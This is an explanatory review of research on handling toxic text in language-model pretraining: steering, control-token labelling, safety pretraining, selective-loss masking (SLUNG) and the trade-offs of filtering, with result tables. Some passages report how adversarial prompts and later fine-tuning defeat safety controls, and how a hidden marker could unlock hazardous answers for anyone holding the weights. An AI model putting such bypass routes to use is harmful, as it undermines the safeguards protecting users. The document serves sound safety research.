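The steering method in these experiments comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced it as a way to make models answer more truthfully. It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is writing. To use it against toxicity, a developer first runs labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and fits a probe to every attention head. The developer keeps only the heads with the most accurate probes, which were the top 30 in Li and colleagues' experiments. For each of these heads, the developer then finds a direction that separates harmless from toxic text. This can be the direction the probe has learned or the line between the average toxic activation and the average harmless one. As the model writes, the program changes the output of each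 chosen head at every token:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × *v*

Here *v* is the direction away from toxicity, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

The researchers tested the steered models on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, since a model can avoid toxicity by writing nonsense. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained with 10 percent 4chan data. It also shows results for two forms of post-training tried as alternatives to steering: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers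 to favour the better one. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

| Control | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
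| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any control, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic with every form of control in the table. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose beyond that share but stayed below the clean model's level. The toy experiment does not explain this rise, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

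Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the one trained on 4chan, because medium and strong steering also raised its loss more than the clean model's. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity from about 14 to about 25. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as 2.85 for the 4chan model with medium steering and 2.88 for the clean model with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues fitted their head probes to ToxiGen, and if they steered with those same probes, the method had an advantage on prompts from that dataset.

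The DPO results are better evidence for the general argument because they don't depend on steering and because many developers use this kind of training. DPO barely improved the clean model but cut the 4chan model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0, with little increase in loss. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points. Whether toxic pretraining data helps may therefore depend on the post-training method. Nobody can tell from models of this size whether the DPO result would hold in a much larger one.

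### Labelling toxic text during training

A developer can also keep toxic text and tell the model what it is. In conditional training, a program scores each sentence and puts a control token in front of it, a marker that means roughly "good" or "bad". The model learns to predict the whole marked text, so it learns what both kinds of sentence look like. When someone uses the model, the program starts the text with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training. If *x*ᵢ is a sentence and *c*ᵢ its marker, training maximizes

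log p(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ).

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditional training with ordinary training, filtering and several other training objectives. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, scored the training sentences and later the models' output. Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering also did well on toxicity, but conditional training did better and came closest to ordinary training on general language tasks. Those tasks did not include identifying toxic text, so the study does not show whether the labels improved recognition. Because Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the output, the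 toxicity scores have the same weakness as those from experiments that filter and grade with Perspective.

Korbak and colleagues also tested switching to conditional training late, after 50 or 90 percent of ordinary pretraining. Both models ended up more toxic than one trained with labels from the start, and the one that switched later did worse. Even the last 10 percent of training was a far larger share than developers of the time usually spent on fine-tuning. The study therefore supports keeping toxic text in the corpus but counts against leaving all control until after pretraining. Developers may not need to label all the data, however. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's report that its PaLM 2 model got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

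Labels also did less well in Li and colleagues' comparison. They tried two earlier methods that label each training text's toxicity in words or numbers and then prompt the model for non-toxic text. The method that did better on ToxiGen cut toxicity to 19.0, close to the result of weak steering with the 4chan model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same method only reached 30.1, barely below the clean model's 31.2 without any control. A toxic opening may affect the output more than a label for harmless text does.

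Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with rewriting. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, which they defined broadly to include fraud, malware and violence as well as abuse. They inserted a warning tag into harmful passages at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. The model learns to predict this tag like any other token, so the probability it assigns to the tag is a running estimate of whether the text is becoming harmful.

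Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes. At each step it takes several candidate continuations and checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each. It discards the half where the tag is most probable, then keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations. The method controls output through recognition, so it can only avoid harmful text that the model would have tagged.

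Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite mildly harmful pages so that they explained the harm. One example turns the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into essays on why the request was wrong. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) also describes generating new text from toxic sources, for a corpus of public-domain text. Public-domain text is too scarce for the corpus's developers to discard everything toxic.

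To measure the effect of each step, Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them all the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless math problems. Fine-tuning on unrelated material is known to weaken safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
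|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. This is a serious problem for the case for filtering, but the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not insults, and only after two further rounds of training. Most of the later gains came from text that a language model had written to teach good behaviour, so they do not show that raw toxic text is useful.

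### Meta's reasons for not filtering Llama 2

Meta is the best-known developer to have defended this approach in print. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's open-weight models of the same name, says that Meta excluded sites with a lot of personal information but did no other additional filtering of the pretraining data. Soldaini and colleagues interpret this as a decision to handle toxic output later in training. The main reason *Llama 2* gives is that a model trained on unfiltered data is useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. It adds that heavy filtering can accidentally erase demographic groups from the data, and that a model trained without it needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour.

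The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Meta cites Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, whose work supports the concern about erasing groups. Meta's expectation about hate speech classification is plausible, but its paper gives no detection scores. Meta reports the claim about fewer examples as its own observation, without figures. It also cites Korbak and colleagues for that claim, but their fine-tuning experiments started only from models with ordinary pretraining, so the experiments cannot show whether a filtered model would have needed more examples. Li and colleagues' DPO result, published two years later, is closer to what Meta described, though they measured how toxic a model is after a fixed amount of training, not how many examples it needs.

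Meta also kept little toxic text. A classifier trained on ToxiGen gave about 0.2 percent of documents a score of 0.5 or higher. Each document's score is the average of its lines' scores, so a long page with one hateful paragraph would fall below 0.5. The share is still far below the 10 percent 4chan that worked best for Li and colleagues, and a developer cannot use their result to predict what removing so little toxic text would do.

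The pretrained Llama 2 models were no less toxic than their competitors. Between 21 and 26 percent of their continuations of ToxiGen prompts were toxic, depending on the model's size, compared with 15 percent for the smallest Falcon model and 23 percent for the largest. Meta speculates that its light filtering may be the reason and warns against deploying the pretrained models without further safety work.

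For its own chat models, Meta first had annotators write prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, together with safe replies. After a few thousand of these examples, it switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators picked the safer of several answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the chat model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Meta also generated answers with a safety instruction in the prompt and trained the model to give similar answers without it. Adding adversarial prompts to the reinforcement learning raised safety scores and removed many of the worst answers, with no visible loss of helpfulness. These scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

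### Whether suppression holds

The main objection to this approach is that the model has learned to write toxic text, and whatever suppresses it can fail. Both sides accept this. Li and colleagues cite research which found that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output but leaves it in place, and Maini and colleagues make the same point with the slogan "alignment is *not* unlearning". Li and colleagues reason that if developers can't remove the mechanism, they should help the model represent toxicity more clearly so that they can control it better. Maini and colleagues conclude that developers should instead change what the model learns in the first place.

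The fine-tuning experiments support Maini and colleagues. Immediately after safety training, all of their models complied with almost no harmful requests, including the one pretrained on ordinary web text. A short round of fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled that model's rate of compliance, while the models pretrained for safety changed only a little. Compliance was about 30 percent when the warning tags were added at the fine-tuning stage and about 8 percent when they were used throughout pretraining. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) also supports acting during training. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence. In the best case, it left about a third as much toxicity as alternatives such as DPO.

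Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their controlled models on unrelated text, so nobody knows whether the 4chan model's advantage would last after such fine-tuning. They did test 200 adversarial prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, these succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on both the clean model and the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data. Strong steering reduced the rate to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 prompts, which could easily be chance, and both rates are too high for a developer to rely on steering alone.

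Defenders can reply that no developer has to rely on one safeguard. A company that runs its own model can combine post-training with steering, a guard model and an output filter, and someone who only sends it prompts cannot remove any of them by fine-tuning. Models trained on filtered data need these safeguards too. Li and colleagues' clean model still scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, and Welbl and colleagues got lower toxicity by filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered data than by using their strictest training-data filter. If developers have to build the later safeguards anyway, it makes sense to choose the pretraining data that helps those safeguards work best.

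This reply is much weaker for models with public weights. Anyone who downloads Li and colleagues' 4chan model can run it without steering, and it is then more toxic than the clean model. Layers can also fail together if they depend on the same judgement of what counts as toxic. For example, hate that the steering probes miss may also get past a guard model trained on similar labels. Finally, every method that trains on raw toxic text in the ordinary way first teaches the model to write it, which is why Wang and colleagues used such a model as a baseline for context-only training.

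## The case for keeping toxic text as context only

Wang and colleagues call their version of context-only training SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). It trains the model to use an insult as context for predicting the harmless words that follow, but not to write the insult itself.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of two roles. A token is a target when the model predicts it, and context when the model uses it to predict later tokens. Ordinary pretraining gives every token both roles, but some existing methods separate them. For example, when developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers, they often drop or reduce the loss on the questions because they want the model to answer questions, not write them. SLUNG applies the same approach to abusive text during pretraining.

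Wang and colleagues hope that if training never rewards a model for writing abuse, attackers will find it harder to make the model do so, but they leave testing this to future work. A model that reads insults well may still need only a little fine-tuning to write them.

### The SLUNG objective

Before training, a classifier scores each span of text for risk. Wang and colleagues use Dolma's sentence classifier, so every token in a sentence has the same score. A threshold turns the score into a label *l*ᵢ for each token *x*ᵢ, with 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk. The loss for a document is

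L = −Σᵢ [ *l*ᵢ · f(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *l*ᵢ) · log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

Low-risk tokens carry the ordinary loss, even when high-risk tokens come before them. High-risk tokens carry the function f, which can be anything that doesn't encourage the model to produce them. Wang and colleagues try two choices:

- Masked SLUNG sets f to 0, so the prediction of a flagged token has no effect on training.
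- Unlikelihood SLUNG sets f to log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the flagged token. With the minus sign in front, the loss grows as p rises.

The table compares the three losses when the model gives a flagged insult a probability of 0.6 and a probability of 0.01. Losses are in nats (natural-log units). The push is how strongly, and in which direction, training moves the raw score used to compute the token's probability.

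| Loss on the flagged token | Loss at p = 0.6 | Push at p = 0.6 | Loss at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | up 0.40 | 4.61 | up 0.99 |
| Masked | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Unlikelihood | 0.92 | down 0.60 | 0.01 | down 0.01 |

Ordinary training raises the probability of an insult, most strongly when the model had assigned it a low one. The unlikelihood loss lowers that probability, with the most effect when it is high and almost none when it is already low. Masking excludes the insult from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict or avoid it, whatever its probability.

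Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) développed the unlikelihood loss for a different problem. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, they used it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always picked its most probable next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Their token-level method penalizes words that have already appeared in the passage, but never the correct next word, which keeps its ordinary loss so the model still learns what to write.

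Unlikelihood SLUNG penalizes the word the author wrote without specifying a replacement. According to the formula, the probability taken from that word goes to the others, and words that were already likely gain the most. If the second most likely word is another insult, the loss on this token makes that insult more probable. The model would have to see the second insult as a flagged token elsewhere to learn to avoid it too.

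### How a later word trains the model to read an insult

Suppose a page says "Sam called another user a [INSULT]. The moderators banned him." The classifier flags the first sentence and passes the second. After reading "The moderators", the model has to predict "banned". Suppose it gives "banned" a probability of 0.05 if its activations carry no sign that Sam insulted someone, and 0.40 if they do. Representing the insult then reduces the loss on "banned" from 3.00 nats to 0.92, and this reduction of 2.08 nats rewards the model for doing so. The probabilities are invented, but a training program calculates the loss the same way.

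To adjust the model, the program works backwards from the loss and computes how a small change in each activation would have affected the loss. The model predicts "banned" from its activations at "moderators", which include information that attention collected from earlier positions, including [INSULT]. A change in the activations at [INSULT] would therefore have changed the loss on "banned". So the program also adjusts the weights that computed the activations at [INSULT], so that next time those activations carry more information that helps predict "banned".

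If *h*ₖ stands for the activations at a flagged token *k*, and ℓⱼ for the ordinary loss on a later token *j*, the gradient that reaches *h*ₖ in the masked version is

∂L/∂*h*ₖ = Σ over *j* > *k* of (1 − *l*ⱼ) · ∂ℓⱼ/∂*h*ₖ

The factor (1 − *l*ⱼ) removes the loss on every later flagged token, so only harmless tokens contribute. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on post-training, uses a similar chain of derivatives to separate a token's effect as a label from its effect as context.

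Wang and colleagues say that masking leaves attention as the only way to train the activations at a high-risk token. This is strictly true only when the next token is also flagged. In the example, the full stop is the last flagged token, and the model predicts "The" from its activations there, so the loss on "The" reaches those activations directly. The token after [INSULT] is the flagged full stop, so the loss on later words can reach the activations at [INSULT] only through attention.

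How much a model learns through attention in this way is an open question. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested it by training models without any gradient from later losses to earlier positions. Small models such as GPT-2 performed almost as well, and the features that helped them predict the next word were mostly the ones that also helped later. The drop in performance was larger in bigger models, and no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. This is a slight concern for SLUNG, because masking a flagged span removes the training signal from predicting the next word and leaves only the signal from later losses, which small models seem to use least. But Wu and colleagues never removed the next-word signal, so their result doesn't show how well a model would learn from the later signal alone.

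The model can also represent flagged text using features it learned from other text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a feature at one position into three parts: the loss on the next token, the losses on later tokens whose predictions use this position, and all the training signal that doesn't pass through this position. The third part matters because the model applies the same weights at every position, so a model that learns from harmless sentences to track who is speaking to whom will also do so in an abusive one.

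Rofin and colleagues measured these parts in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the immediate loss does not reward the model for tracking them. The model still learned to represent them, mostly through shared weights and to a smaller degree through later losses. The total push towards representing these squares was weaker, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 10.1 on the researchers' scale, against 12.1 to 19.1 for squares that did affect the next move. Othello is very different from abusive text, but the result suggests that a model can learn a feature without an immediate reward, though less strongly.

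### When the signal should be weak

The gradient formula also implies that some toxic text should teach a masked model very little. What follows is reasoning from the objective, and no experiment has tested these cases separately. The reward for representing an insult is the total reduction in loss on the later harmless tokens:

reward = Σ over later unflagged *j* of [ ℓⱼ without the information − ℓⱼ with it ]

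If the text after the insult doesn't depend on it, every term is close to zero. For example, if a forum user insulted someone and then asked about printer drivers, knowing about the insult wouldn't help predict the question. The terms are also small if other words already provide the same information. On a page titled "Users banned for abuse", the model could predict "banned" without understanding the insult.

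If the classifier flags everything after the insult, the sum has no terms. This could happen in a long exchange of slurs, where the model gets no training signal for understanding the earlier ones because no harmless text follows them. In the unlikelihood version, the later flagged tokens still carry a loss. A model that represents the first slur can tell that another is likely and reduce that loss by lowering the next slur's probability. It would then be learning to recognize where abuse occurs so that it can avoid writing it.

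The sum is also empty if the document ends with the insult, as many comments do. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, but the next document is usually unrelated, so it adds little.

By this reasoning, masked training should work best on text in which people react to abuse, such as news reports, moderated threads and arguments where someone objects. Many of these pages are what Mendu and colleagues call topical, and a filter that could identify them would keep them anyway. The advantage of context-only training over a very good filter would then come from abusive pages that contain informative replies. Such pages may be common. In Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter, Wang and colleagues found that 97 million of the 212 million tokens were in sentences that scored as not toxic. This doesn't show how many of those sentences followed abuse or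 depended on it.

A model can also learn unwelcome things from context. If the usual reply to an insult in the training data is "she had it coming", and the classifier doesn't flag that reply, the model learns to write it after insults, even if the insults themselves are masked.

Yuan and colleagues found that corrupted tokens can harm a model even when the loss on them is masked. They replaced about 10 percent of the tokens in a corpus with wrong words that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding text. Training on this corpus made models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss at exactly the corrupted positions undid none of the damage in either of two models. In a separate test, they kept all the losses and added a learned signal to the input that marked each corrupted token as unreliable, which undid about 40 percent of the damage.

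The wrong words in this experiment were errors rather than abuse, so it bears on SLUNG only indirectly. It supports the premise, which Wang and colleagues rely on, that a token still affects what the model learns when no loss is computed on it. But it also shows that masking a token's loss doesn't protect the model when the harm comes through the context, and that labelling the token may work better in such cases.

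### Labelling errors under each loss

Classifier mistakes affect the two versions of SLUNG very differently. Under masking, if the classifier wrongly flags "My gay uncle came to dinner", the model isn't trained to write that sentence but can still use it to predict the next one. One such error does almost no harm. If the classifier regularly flags a dialect, the model gets less practice in writing that dialect. This resembles the bias that Dodge and colleagues found in filtering, but it is milder because the model still reads the text.

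Under the unlikelihood loss, the same error teaches the model to avoid ordinary English. If the model gave "to" a probability of 0.6 after "My gay uncle came", training would push that probability down as hard as the insult's in the table above. Correct flags also cause some of this damage when the classifier labels whole sentences. Most of the words in "Sam called another user a [INSULT]" are harmless, and some are probably easier to predict than the insult. The unlikelihood loss is largest for predictable tokens, so it may penalize "a" more than the insult.

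Wang and colleagues use different toxicity thresholds for masking and unlikelihood training. The masked version masks the loss on every sentence in the Reddit text that scores above 0.0001, a total of 115 million tokens. The unlikelihood version penalizes only the 34 million tokens in sentences that score above 0.99, because penalizing the rest made the model slightly worse. It trains normally on the other 81 million tokens. This avoids penalizing a lot of harmless text, but it also trains the model to write text that may well be toxic.

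If the classifier misses a toxic sentence, the sentence gets the ordinary loss under either version, so the model learns to write it. A miss could do more harm than it would under filtering, because the surrounding text is kept. If the classifier flags one insult but misses an insulting reply, the model learns to answer abuse with abuse. A filter that deleted the first insult would have removed that connection. Masking makes misses easier to avoid, because a developer can set a very low threshold for flagging text without penalizing the harmless text it catches.

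Selective loss may work even with a fair number of labeling errors. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens to keep models from learning unwanted capabilities, reports that the method works without perfect labels, but warns that some influential tokens may pass the classifier because their influence is hard to trace. Neither point establishes whether selective loss can tolerate such errors on toxic text, where a single missed slur is a complete example of what the developer wants to prevent.

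### Earlier uses of selective loss

Others had already dropped the loss on some tokens, but Wang and colleagues do so for a new reason, and that reason affects which tokens they choose and what counts as success.

To train models more efficiently, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, first trained a reference model on high-quality text. They then scored each token by its excess loss, which is the training model's loss minus the reference model's. A high score means that the model still has something to learn and that a good model can learn it. Their smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, took all the text as input, but they computed the loss only on the 60 percent of tokens with the highest scores. After further training on mathematical web pages, it averaged 38.1 percent on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 percent for the same model trained with the loss computed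 on every token.

A selection rule like this might drop many insults, because a reference model trained on clean text would predict them badly. But it would keep an insult that the reference model predicted well, since the score measures how useful a token is for learning, not how harmful it is.

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, designed a "goldfish loss" to stop models from reproducing copyrighted or private text word for word. It leaves a fixed fraction of tokens, such as one in four, out of the training loss, choosing them by a formula applied to the preceding words. It therefore skips the same tokens every time a passage appears, so the model never learns the complete sequence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of the articles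 with the standard loss and none with the goldfish loss.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reproduced the effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters while dropping only 2 percent of tokens, and found no loss of performance on other tasks. This is the best evidence that masking works in larger models than Wang and colleagues trained, but it concerns exact copying. A goldfish model has to guess each dropped word, and any wrong guess breaks the copy. A model meant to avoid writing abuse must guess something harmless, so a different insult would still be a failure. The goldfish loss also drops a given word in only some passages, so the model still learns to write it from the others.

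In the goldfish experiments, models trained with this loss needed more text to predict new text as well as a standard model. They did about equally well when both had received a loss on the same number of tokens. SLUNG has the same disadvantage, since it uses computing time to process flagged tokens without training the model to predict them. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, masking affected only about 3 percent of all tokens, so the disadvantage was small.

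*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token in a fine-tuning dataset for its risk to the model's safety and excludes the riskiest share from the loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks the loss on a special "quarantine" marker, so that the model responds to the marker but never learns to produce it. Of two 120-billion-parameter models compared, the one trained with this mask was markedly safer after fine-tuning on risky advice. The reason is poorly understood, according to the paper, so the gradient argument may not fully explain what masking does.

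### Whether a model should also predict harmful text

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned to predict the answers it should refuse to give. They work on hazardous biology, where dangerous questions closely resemble legitimate ones. They put a marker before each hazardous sentence and continue pretraining with the ordinary loss on everything except the marker. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Users of the finished system never receive the marker.

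In a model with 14 billion parameters, this method cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, while accuracy on general and biological knowledge fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Training on refusals without the hazardous answers cut hazardous accuracy to 1.9 percent, but general and biological accuracy fell to 47.9 percent because the model also refused many harmless questions. Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54).

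If the same holds for abuse, masking has a drawback, because a model trained to write insults might be better at telling them from harmless remarks. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with masking the hazardous sentences while keeping them as context. Their results show that knowing the dangerous material helps a model refuse precisely, and a model trained with masking may acquire some of that knowledge by reading. Their method also assumes that the developer keeps the weights private, since anyone who had them could supply the marker and get the hazardous answers. A model trained with masking has no learned habit of writing abuse that a marker could switch on.

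## Does removing toxic text damage recognition?

People who want to keep toxic text in pretraining, whether for ordinary training or as context only, usually assume that a model trained without it will be worse at recognizing it. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from Longpre and colleagues, who filtered two corpora at several strengths, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and fine-tuned each model to detect toxic text. Their strictest filter clearly damaged detection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The evidence that milder filtering hurts detection is much weaker, and it is unclear how much the lack of toxic text explains any of the losses.

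### How Longpre and colleagues tested it

The two corpora were C4 and the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including books, court opinions, computer code and web pages. The copy of C4 had not been through the usual word-list filter. Longpre and colleagues scored every document with Perspective and made five versions of each corpus by removing documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They made a sixth version using the word list instead. For C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8 percent of the text (documents that scored below 0.06), so toxic text made up a slightly larger share of what was left.

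The thresholds used by Longpre and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues aren't comparable. Welbl and colleagues kept 85 percent of C4's documents at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept 86 percent of the text at 0.7. The missing word-list filter probably explains part of the difference. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, so filtering them out removes a larger share of the text than of the documents. The share of text kept is therefore a better guide to a filter's strength than its threshold.

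After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model separately on Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 1.28 million examples, far more than any of the three datasets contains. Any gap between the models therefore remained after extensive training on labelled examples. The researchers measured AUROC on held-out examples and reported DynaHate's third and fourth rounds of data collection as two separate tests.

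They measured how often the models generated toxic text, without fine-tuning, in three ways: the share of toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25, the same share for non-toxic prompts, and the average share of toxic continuations for prompts about gender, race and religion. They scored all the output with Perspective, which probably makes the filters look more effective than they are.

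### Results on C4 and the Pile

The table gives the results for C4, with AUROC multiplied by 100. The last two columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model, first for the four recognition tests and then for the three generation measures.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
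| Inverse, below 0.06 removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
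| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic generation and cut recognition by 5.2 percent. Comparing these percentages directly understates the loss in recognition, because toxic generation can fall by 100 percent, while a classifier that only guesses still has an AUROC of 50. If all of the unfiltered model's scores had dropped to the level of guessing, its recognition would have fallen by about 44 percent. The 5.2 percent fall is roughly an eighth of that.

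The loss also varied widely between the tests in the average. The strictest filter lowered the score by 0.9 points on ToxiGen, 1.8 on Social Bias Frames, 6.9 on round 3 of DynaHate and 8.6 on round 4. In round 4, the unfiltered model ranked a harmless entry above a hateful one in 15.8 percent of pairs, and the filtered model did so in 24.4 percent, an increase of about half. DynaHate accounts for about 86 percent of the total loss, partly because its two rounds count separately in the average. If they counted as one test, the average loss would be about 4 percent instead of 5.2.

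One plausible reason for the difference is that surface cues picked up in fine-tuning don't help a model much on DynaHate's deliberately deceptive entries, so it has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining. On ToxiGen, fine-tuning may teach a model to recognize GPT-3's writing habits, whatever it saw in pretraining. Li and colleagues, who used prompts instead of fine-tuning, found that toxic pretraining text did help on ToxiGen.

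The losses on the Pile were smaller. The filter at 0.3 kept 60.1 percent of the text, almost the same share as on C4, but recognition fell by only 2.7 percent and generation by 31.1 percent. DynaHate scores fell by 3.4 points in round 3 and 2.8 in round 4, less than half the C4 losses. Social Bias Frames fell by 2.3 points and ToxiGen by 0.9, much as they had on C4. The collapse on DynaHate therefore occurred only in the model trained on C4 filtered at 0.3. Its round 4 score was 6.3 points lower than at a threshold of 0.5, whereas the milder filters had lowered the score by only 2.3 points in total. The additional 15 percent of C4 removed at 0.3 may have contained something important, or that training run may have gone badly by chance. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

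For a developer who mainly wants less toxic output, the middle thresholds look better than either extreme. On C4, the lightest filter did not reduce toxic generation. Filtering at 0.5 reduced it by 35 percent and lowered recognition by 1.8 percent. Filtering at 0.3 reduced toxic generation by another 17 percentage points but nearly tripled the total recognition loss. The word list was a worse choice on C4 because it lowered recognition as much as the classifier at 0.5 but reduced toxic generation by only 25.6 percent. On the Pile, the two did about equally well. Both lowered recognition by 1.6 percent, while the word list reduced toxic generation by 28.0 percent and the classifier at 0.5 reduced it by 26.7 percent.

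Longpre and colleagues instead argue that developers should use pretraining to improve recognition, because they can reduce toxic output afterward by instruction tuning or by steering the model as it generates text. This advice holds only if the recognition losses are real, result from removing toxic text, and are hard to repair after pretraining.

### Two sets of scores for the same corpus

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which used a classifier that Google had built to favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. The quality filter results include a second set of scores for a model trained on all of C4, which differ from the first set.

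| Pretraining data | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4, as reported with the toxicity filters | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| All of C4, as reported with the quality filters | 93.1 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| C4 after the strictest quality filter | 93.3 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 86.6 |
| C4 after the inverse toxicity filter | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |

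The two unfiltered scores differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on DynaHate round 3. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why in either the first or the peer-reviewed version of the paper. They may have pretrained two models on C4, or fine-tuned one model twice. Either way, the two scores should agree, but the gap between them is about as large as the change most of the mild filters appear to make. For example, the round 3 score with the 0.9 filter is 1.5 points below the first unfiltered score but 0.1 points above the second.

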